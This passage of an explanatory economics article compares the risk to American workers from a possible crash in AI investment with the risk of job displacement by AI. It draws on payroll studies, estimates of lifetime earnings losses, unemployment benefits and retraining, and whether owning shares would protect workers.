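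Raising rates before a crash would give the Fed more room to cut afterwards. It would also make a crash more likely by putting pressure on share prices and on borrowers such as CoreWeave. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, so housing could do little to make up for lost data-centre construction unless mortgage rates fall.

The AI boom is one of the causes of today's inflation, so inflation could matter less after a crash than it does now. Several Fed officials blame data centres for driving up demand for chips, electronic parts, electricity and copper. Baker writes that prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. If companies stopped building data centres, much of this pressure would disappear, and a fall in household spending would slow other price rises. Long-term interest rates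 might also fall as companies borrowed less. The Fed could then cut rates sooner than one would expect from today's inflation.

Energy prices are harder to deal with, because fighting with Iran has raised them and a fall in AI investment would not end the fighting. If AI shares crashed while oil prices were rising, cutting interest rates quickly could let higher energy costs spread to other prices, while waiting would let more companies fail and lay off workers. Even immediate cuts usually take a year or more to have their full effect on jobs, and they wouldn't create demand for computing power customers don't need.

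## Is a downturn a greater risk to workers than AI taking their jobs?

Over the next year or two, a crash would probably put more Americans out of work than AI will. So far AI seems to have reduced hiring in a few kinds of work, mainly for people in their early twenties, and economists can't find a clear effect on employment as a whole. Over a decade, AI could easily be the greater risk, because it is improving fast and a worker whose occupation shrinks usually loses more than one who is out of work only until a recession ends. Workers could also face both at once.

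### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of displacement, meaning jobs or hiring lost because AI does the work, comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

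The sample showed no general loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had.

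The 19 percent overstates how many young people are out of work. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, and 10 who would have become programmers train as electricians instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 people, a gap of 18 percent, although everybody has a job. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent, which is still poor compared with the 11 percent growth among people aged 35 to 40.

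AI is a plausible but unproven cause of the gap. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and allow for remote work and higher interest rates. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid. But the gap shrinks when the researchers allow for differences in education between occupations, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

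Economists at the New York Fed estimate that remote work, which makes novices harder to train, accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to McKinsey Quarterly. AI could also be having an effect, because the estimate covers unemployment among all young graduates, not employment in the jobs exposed to AI.

### Little effect on jobs, perhaps more on pay

Yale's Budget Lab sees no clear effect of AI across the economy, McKinsey Quarterly reports. Fed Governor Michael Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw significant evidence that AI was making some workers more productive and creating new occupations, IANS reports.

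AI might reduce pay before it reduces jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. In the jobs with the heaviest AI use, they found no detectable change in employment after 2023 but 6.7 percent lower real wage growth. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, with the largest effects among the lowest paid.

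Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the opposite, an effect on young people's employment but none on base pay. Edlich and Slok combine workers of all ages, so they could easily miss a fall in hiring of 23-year-olds. But combining ages doesn't explain the fall in wages, because average pay should rise in an occupation that hires fewer beginners. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, which helped finance Anthropic's chips. Until somebody reconciles the two results, the wage effect is less certain than the hiring effect.

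Employers' explanations for job cuts are a weaker guide. A company that wants to look modern may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and announced cuts don't include posts that companies quietly leave empty. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced from January to October 2026, or about 20 percent, according to 蕃新聞, a Taiwanese news site. They blamed it for 54,836 in all of 2025. But in October 2026 they blamed AI for only 1,265, the fewest of any month this year.

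### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

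The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 even without AI, there would be no gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause of the early losses, since the chatbots of 2023 could do little office work without close supervision.

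In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. This fits the payroll study, but the fall is small. If 20 of every 100 advertisements used to be for beginners, there would now be about 18 or 19.

Low unemployment doesn't rule out AI displacing workers. The unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November, and the number of unemployed people fell by 900,000 (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But the labour force shrank by 1 million over the same year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. Ageing and lower immigration explain some of the shrinkage, but graduates who have given up looking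 for work could also account for some of it.

### Call centres

Many people expected AI to replace call-centre workers first. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide employment in call centres was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls in the previous 62. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind.

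A worldwide fall in call-centre jobs is better evidence of displacement by AI than a fall in one country, because moving a call centre from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total. Better websites and apps could still explain part of the fall, since they let customers solve problems without calling.

National results can differ greatly. The Philippines' outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Slok thinks AI is even helping overseas call centres expand (Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). Both patterns make sense if companies in rich countries use AI for simple calls and send more of the rest abroad.

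In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Who fears the crash more, and who fears AI more

Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute argues that the crash is the true danger to millions of jobs (Scherer, *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*). He reasons that automation removes jobs by making each worker more productive, which AI hasn't done, and cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers by 19 percent. The Canadian economist Jim Stanford agrees, saying that few algorithms can do what people do at work and that every ChatGPT query loses money (Stanford, *Your Job is at Risk from Artificial Intelligence*). The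 writer Cory Doctorow also doubts that AI can do people's jobs, but expects a bust that makes 2008 look like "a golden age" (Gizmodo).

Their low opinion of AI now looks wrong. The programmers in the 2025 study used tools that are now far out of date. Anthropic spent only about 15 percent of its revenue on serving customers in early 2026, and its existing customers have greatly increased their spending. But Scherer himself says that a crash is likely even if AI changes the world, because many data-centre loans come due within a few years and that change might take longer.

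The economist Dean Baker also expects a recession but thinks most people would gain from it. According to Wilkins, in *Pop It Now*, he estimates that the bubble supports about $1 trillion of extra consumer spending, or 3 percent of GDP. That is three times the fall in household spending in the earlier worked example, and it is probably too high if it attributes all the growth in spending above its old average to the bubble. The National Memo's *Bursting The AI Bubble Just Might Be Better For (Almost) Everyone* includes Baker's comparison with the 2001 recession. Workers who keep their jobs might well be better off with cheaper electricity and lower interest rates, but a builder or waiter who loses a job would not be better off for at least a few years.

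Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, puts displacement first. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer AI able to do human work for free should worry Americans more than immigration. "For free" is only a slight exaggeration, since an AI agent can do a small coding job for less than a dollar. But employers may not replace workers quickly even at that price, because they also have to reorganise the work, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Harris's argument is about what AI will be able to do, so it could be right even though payroll data show little displacement yet.

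*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its headline figure from Anthropic's three published scenarios for American jobs, with the losses coming within four years. Burning Glass counts 31.9 million white-collar jobs, so one in five would be 6.4 million. The scenarios are not forecasts, and although Anthropic knows more than most about what its models can do, it also profits if employers believe the models can replace staff.

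### The two risks on the same measures

| | AI crash | Displacement by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Recessions have started about once every six or seven years since the late 1940s, and heavy borrowing adds to the risk | Probably under way for some young workers; no earlier case shows how likely mass displacement is |
| Number of workers | About 1.3 million more unemployed in the worked example, or 4 million on harsher assumptions | 6 million to 16 million may have to change occupation over a decade |
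| Speed | Months | Years so far, mainly through less hiring |
| Work most affected | Construction, equipment making, shops, restaurants | Office support, customer service, programming, some retail |
| Duration | A few years | Possibly permanent for the occupation |
| Lasting loss of earnings | Large for experienced workers | Probably larger, because more people must change occupation |
| Unemployment benefits | Help many people through the worst | Too short for retraining, and rarely reach people who were never hired |
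| Interest-rate cuts | Help after a delay | Create jobs, but often ones that need other skills |

The range of 6 million to 16 million comes from *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), whose central estimate is 11 million. The study covers robots and other automation as well as AI. Ramírez and colleagues expect the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, so most of these people would find other work.

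Displacement could therefore affect many more people than a crash and still raise unemployment by less. The number of people unemployed at any time is roughly the number who lose their jobs each year multiplied by the years each takes to find another. If 1.1 million people a year had to change occupation and each took six months to find work, about 550,000 would be unemployed at a time. That would add about 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate, less than half the rise in the worked example. If 6.4 million jobs, Anthropic's figure, disappeared evenly over four years and each worker took a year to find another, 1.6 million would be unemployed at a time, slightly more than in the example.

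The pace of job losses could change quickly because employers can shrink an office without layoffs. If 10 percent of white-collar workers leave their jobs each year and companies stop replacing them, about 3.2 million jobs disappear in the first year. The ADP data also end in June 2026, before this autumn's new models.

A downturn and AI displacement would hit different workers. Rainey partly credits AI investment for the jobs manufacturers added in November. A crash would put such jobs at risk. Job losses to AI would be concentrated in offices, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women are more exposed to AI on average. These losses would also affect lower-paid workers. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that more than 70 percent of declining employment is in jobs with below-average or low pay, such as office support and sales.

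### How much a lost job costs over a lifetime

A layoff reduces a worker's income long after the worker finds another job. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American social security records to follow men who had been with an employer for at least three years and then lost their jobs in a mass layoff. Over the following 20 years, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if the unemployment rate was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, the loss would be $84,000 or $168,000.

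A deeper recession therefore puts more people out of work and increases the loss to each of them. In the worked example, unemployment would rise from 4.0 to about 4.8 percent, so the smaller loss is the better estimate. Under the harsher assumptions, unemployment would pass 6 percent. Only a recession as severe as the one after 2007 would take it above 8 percent.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. When new jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills the worker doesn't have, the worker moves to an occupation that pays less. Displacement by AI would put more people in this position than an ordinary recession does, because a waiter who loses a job in a slump, for example, can usually be a waiter again two years later.

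Young people who start work in a downturn also earn less. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated when unemployment was 5 percentage points higher earned about 9 percent less at first, and the loss faded over about ten years. They recovered largely by moving to better employers. If AI does the work that beginners used to learn from, 2027 graduates might not be able to catch up in the same way.

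### Benefits, rate cuts and retraining

Unemployment benefits are better suited to a crash than to displacement by AI. Most American states pay them for up to 26 weeks and replace less than half of a typical worker's wages. Congress has usually extended them in severe recessions. A 50-year-old accountant who needs two years of training would use up the benefits long before finishing, and a 23-year-old who has never had a job generally can't claim them.

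Retraining is also difficult. Ramírez and colleagues found that only about one in seven workers in declining occupations could move to a growing one with little or no retraining. About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, says the US has no retraining programmes on the scale it would need. Gioino (2026), in *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI 'reallocation' era arrives*, reports that he compares the situation with farming in the 1930s. Better methods had left too many farmers, and they had nowhere to go until the government put people to work in the Second World War.

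Interest-rate cuts can replace lost spending, but they can't retrain a laid-off paralegal as a nurse. The Fed might not even cut rates if AI took many office workers' jobs while the overall economy looked strong. Its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that lasting productivity gains from AI could raise interest rates, because companies would want to borrow more to invest (Rugaber).

### Both, either or neither

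Brian Judge, who directs research on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the outlook a "coin-flip of nightmares". In Judge, *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch*, he argues that either AI earns too little to repay its lenders, which causes a financial crisis, or it earns enough, which implies job losses without precedent. But whether investors are repaid and whether AI replaces workers are separate matters, so there are four possible outcomes:

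| | AI replaces much labour | AI replaces little labour |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors are repaid** | Profits rise and many workers lose their occupations | AI mainly helps people do their jobs, and customers pay well for it |
| **Investors are not repaid** | AI is capable but too cheap to cover the debt, so a crash and displacement come together | AI disappoints, and workers suffer an ordinary recession |

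Judge relies on an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI will need about $2 trillion of new yearly revenue by 2030. If employers paid all of that to replace workers who cost $100,000 a year each, and only broke even, 20 million people would lose their jobs. But an employer would also pay up to $20,000 a year for AI that made such a worker 20 percent more productive. At that price, AI for 100 million of these workers worldwide would bring in the same $2 trillion without replacing anyone. The real outcome would be some mixture of the two, in proportions that can't be worked out from the revenue alone.

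Investors can also lose money on AI that works well. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on customer service, and AI can do the work for $1 million. The company replaces most of its staff. Competition then pushes the price down to $100,000. The company now has even less reason to rehire staff, but the AI developer's income from it has fallen by 90 percent, and a lender who relied on that income may not be repaid. Stiglitz expects something like this. He says investors are betting on both technical success and limited competition, and that if the technology succeeds but competition is strong, profits "will be driven down to zero".

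Bankruptcies would not bring back jobs lost to AI. A new owner could buy a data centre cheaply and keep running it, and anyone with enough chips could go on using open-weight models. A crash might still slow further job losses to AI, because developers pay for most of their research with revenue and investors' money, which would become scarce. Employers would keep today's AI but might wait longer for better models.

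The other two outcomes are better for workers, at least in the long run. An ordinary bust would hurt them for a few years but leave most occupations intact. In the other outcome, which optimists hope for, AI mainly helps people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that employment has been flat or rising in occupations where people use AI mostly as an aid.

### Do recessions speed up automation?

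Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, studied routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and assembly work, which computers and machines have been replacing since the 1980s. They found that essentially all of the employment losses in these jobs came during recessions, and that the jobs didn't return afterwards.

Consider a company that employs 100 clerks and could manage with 80 if it used AI well. In good times it might let 5 people a year retire without replacing them. In a recession it lays off 25 because sales are down, and then hires only 5 when sales recover. The same 20 jobs disappear, but in one year instead of four, and the people who held them have to look for work when few companies are hiring.

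Hershbein and Kahn (2018) found signs of this in job advertisements after the 2007 recession. Employers in the hardest-hit American cities began to ask for more skills, and were still doing so at the end of 2015. They also invested more in equipment. If the higher requirements had only reflected a surplus of applicants, employers should have dropped them as the job market recovered.

The pattern does not hold in every country. Graetz and Michaels (2017) studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries and found that industries with more routine work or more robots had not recently been slower than others to regain jobs. The US may differ because its employers can lay people off more easily.

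A crash in AI would be unusual because the industry in trouble would be the one selling the automation. Some customers might avoid a supplier that could go bankrupt, and falling wages would make workers cheaper to keep. But companies can rent AI by the month instead of buying an expensive machine, and a surplus of chips would make it even cheaper. On balance, a recession would probably cause workers to lose their jobs to AI sooner, mostly in the office jobs where AI already works well.

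### Could displacement cause the recession?

Earlier this year the investment firm Citrini Research described how AI job losses could cause a downturn. In its scenario, companies replace office staff with AI and spend the higher profits on more AI. The former staff take lower-paid jobs and spend less, until the whole consumer economy weakens. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* notes that Citrini presented this as a scenario, not a forecast. Citrini's scenario dated the first wave of layoffs to early 2026, but unemployment fell over the year to November, and consumer spending was still growing well in the third quarter.

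Job losses to AI could cause a downturn by reducing spending, but only if a great many workers lost their jobs. Suppose 5 million people lose jobs that paid $60,000 a year and find no other work, and their $300 billion of wages goes to company owners. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 30, total spending falls by $180 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP. About 12.5 million people would have to be out of work at once to match the loss of output in the worked example. Companies might invest some of the profits or cut their prices, which would reduce the damage.

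Anil Kashyap, an economist at the University of Chicago, objects that Citrini has large organisations changing "way, way more quickly than is plausible". Slower change gives people time to find other jobs and the Fed time to respond.

Fear of losing jobs to AI could hurt the economy sooner than actual job losses. Robert Shiller, another Nobel laureate, worries that gloomy expectations about AI could bring about what people fear (Fortune (2026)). If worry about their jobs led Americans to cut their spending by 1 percent, demand would fall by about $200 billion, more than in the example with 5 million displaced workers.

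### Would owning AI shares protect workers?

If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, an obvious defence is for workers to own shares. Reuters reports that labour's share of national income fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. The decline began well before generative AI, but each further fall of one percentage point would move about $300 billion a year from workers to owners.

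Many workers already own some shares. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) cites surveys in which 62 percent of Americans said they owned stocks, and about 54 percent of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had an investment account. Most of them own too little to replace a wage. Barr says the richest tenth of households have nearly three-quarters of all wealth, while the poorer half have 2 percent.

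Suppose someone who earns $60,000 has $20,000 in a fund that follows the S&P 500. According to Scherer, eight big technology companies make up nearly 40 percent of that index, so about $8,000 is in companies that depend heavily on AI. If their shares doubled, the worker would gain $8,000, or about seven weeks' pay. To make up for the $84,000 that a typical layoff costs, the worker would have to own $84,000 of those shares before they doubled. Workers in their early twenties, who seem to be losing the most from AI so far, have had the least time to save.

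AI shares also fail to protect a worker when capable AI becomes cheap, because the worker could lose a job to AI and see the shares halve in the same year. A fund that holds the whole market is safer because it includes companies that use AI and would gain from cheaper labour. However, competition may force those companies to pass the savings on to customers.

Governments would face the same difficulty if they tried to share the gains with everyone. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A tax on AI companies could pay for this if they became very profitable. But if competition passed most of the gains to customers as lower prices, the government would have to tax a much wider range of businesses or people to raise the same amount.
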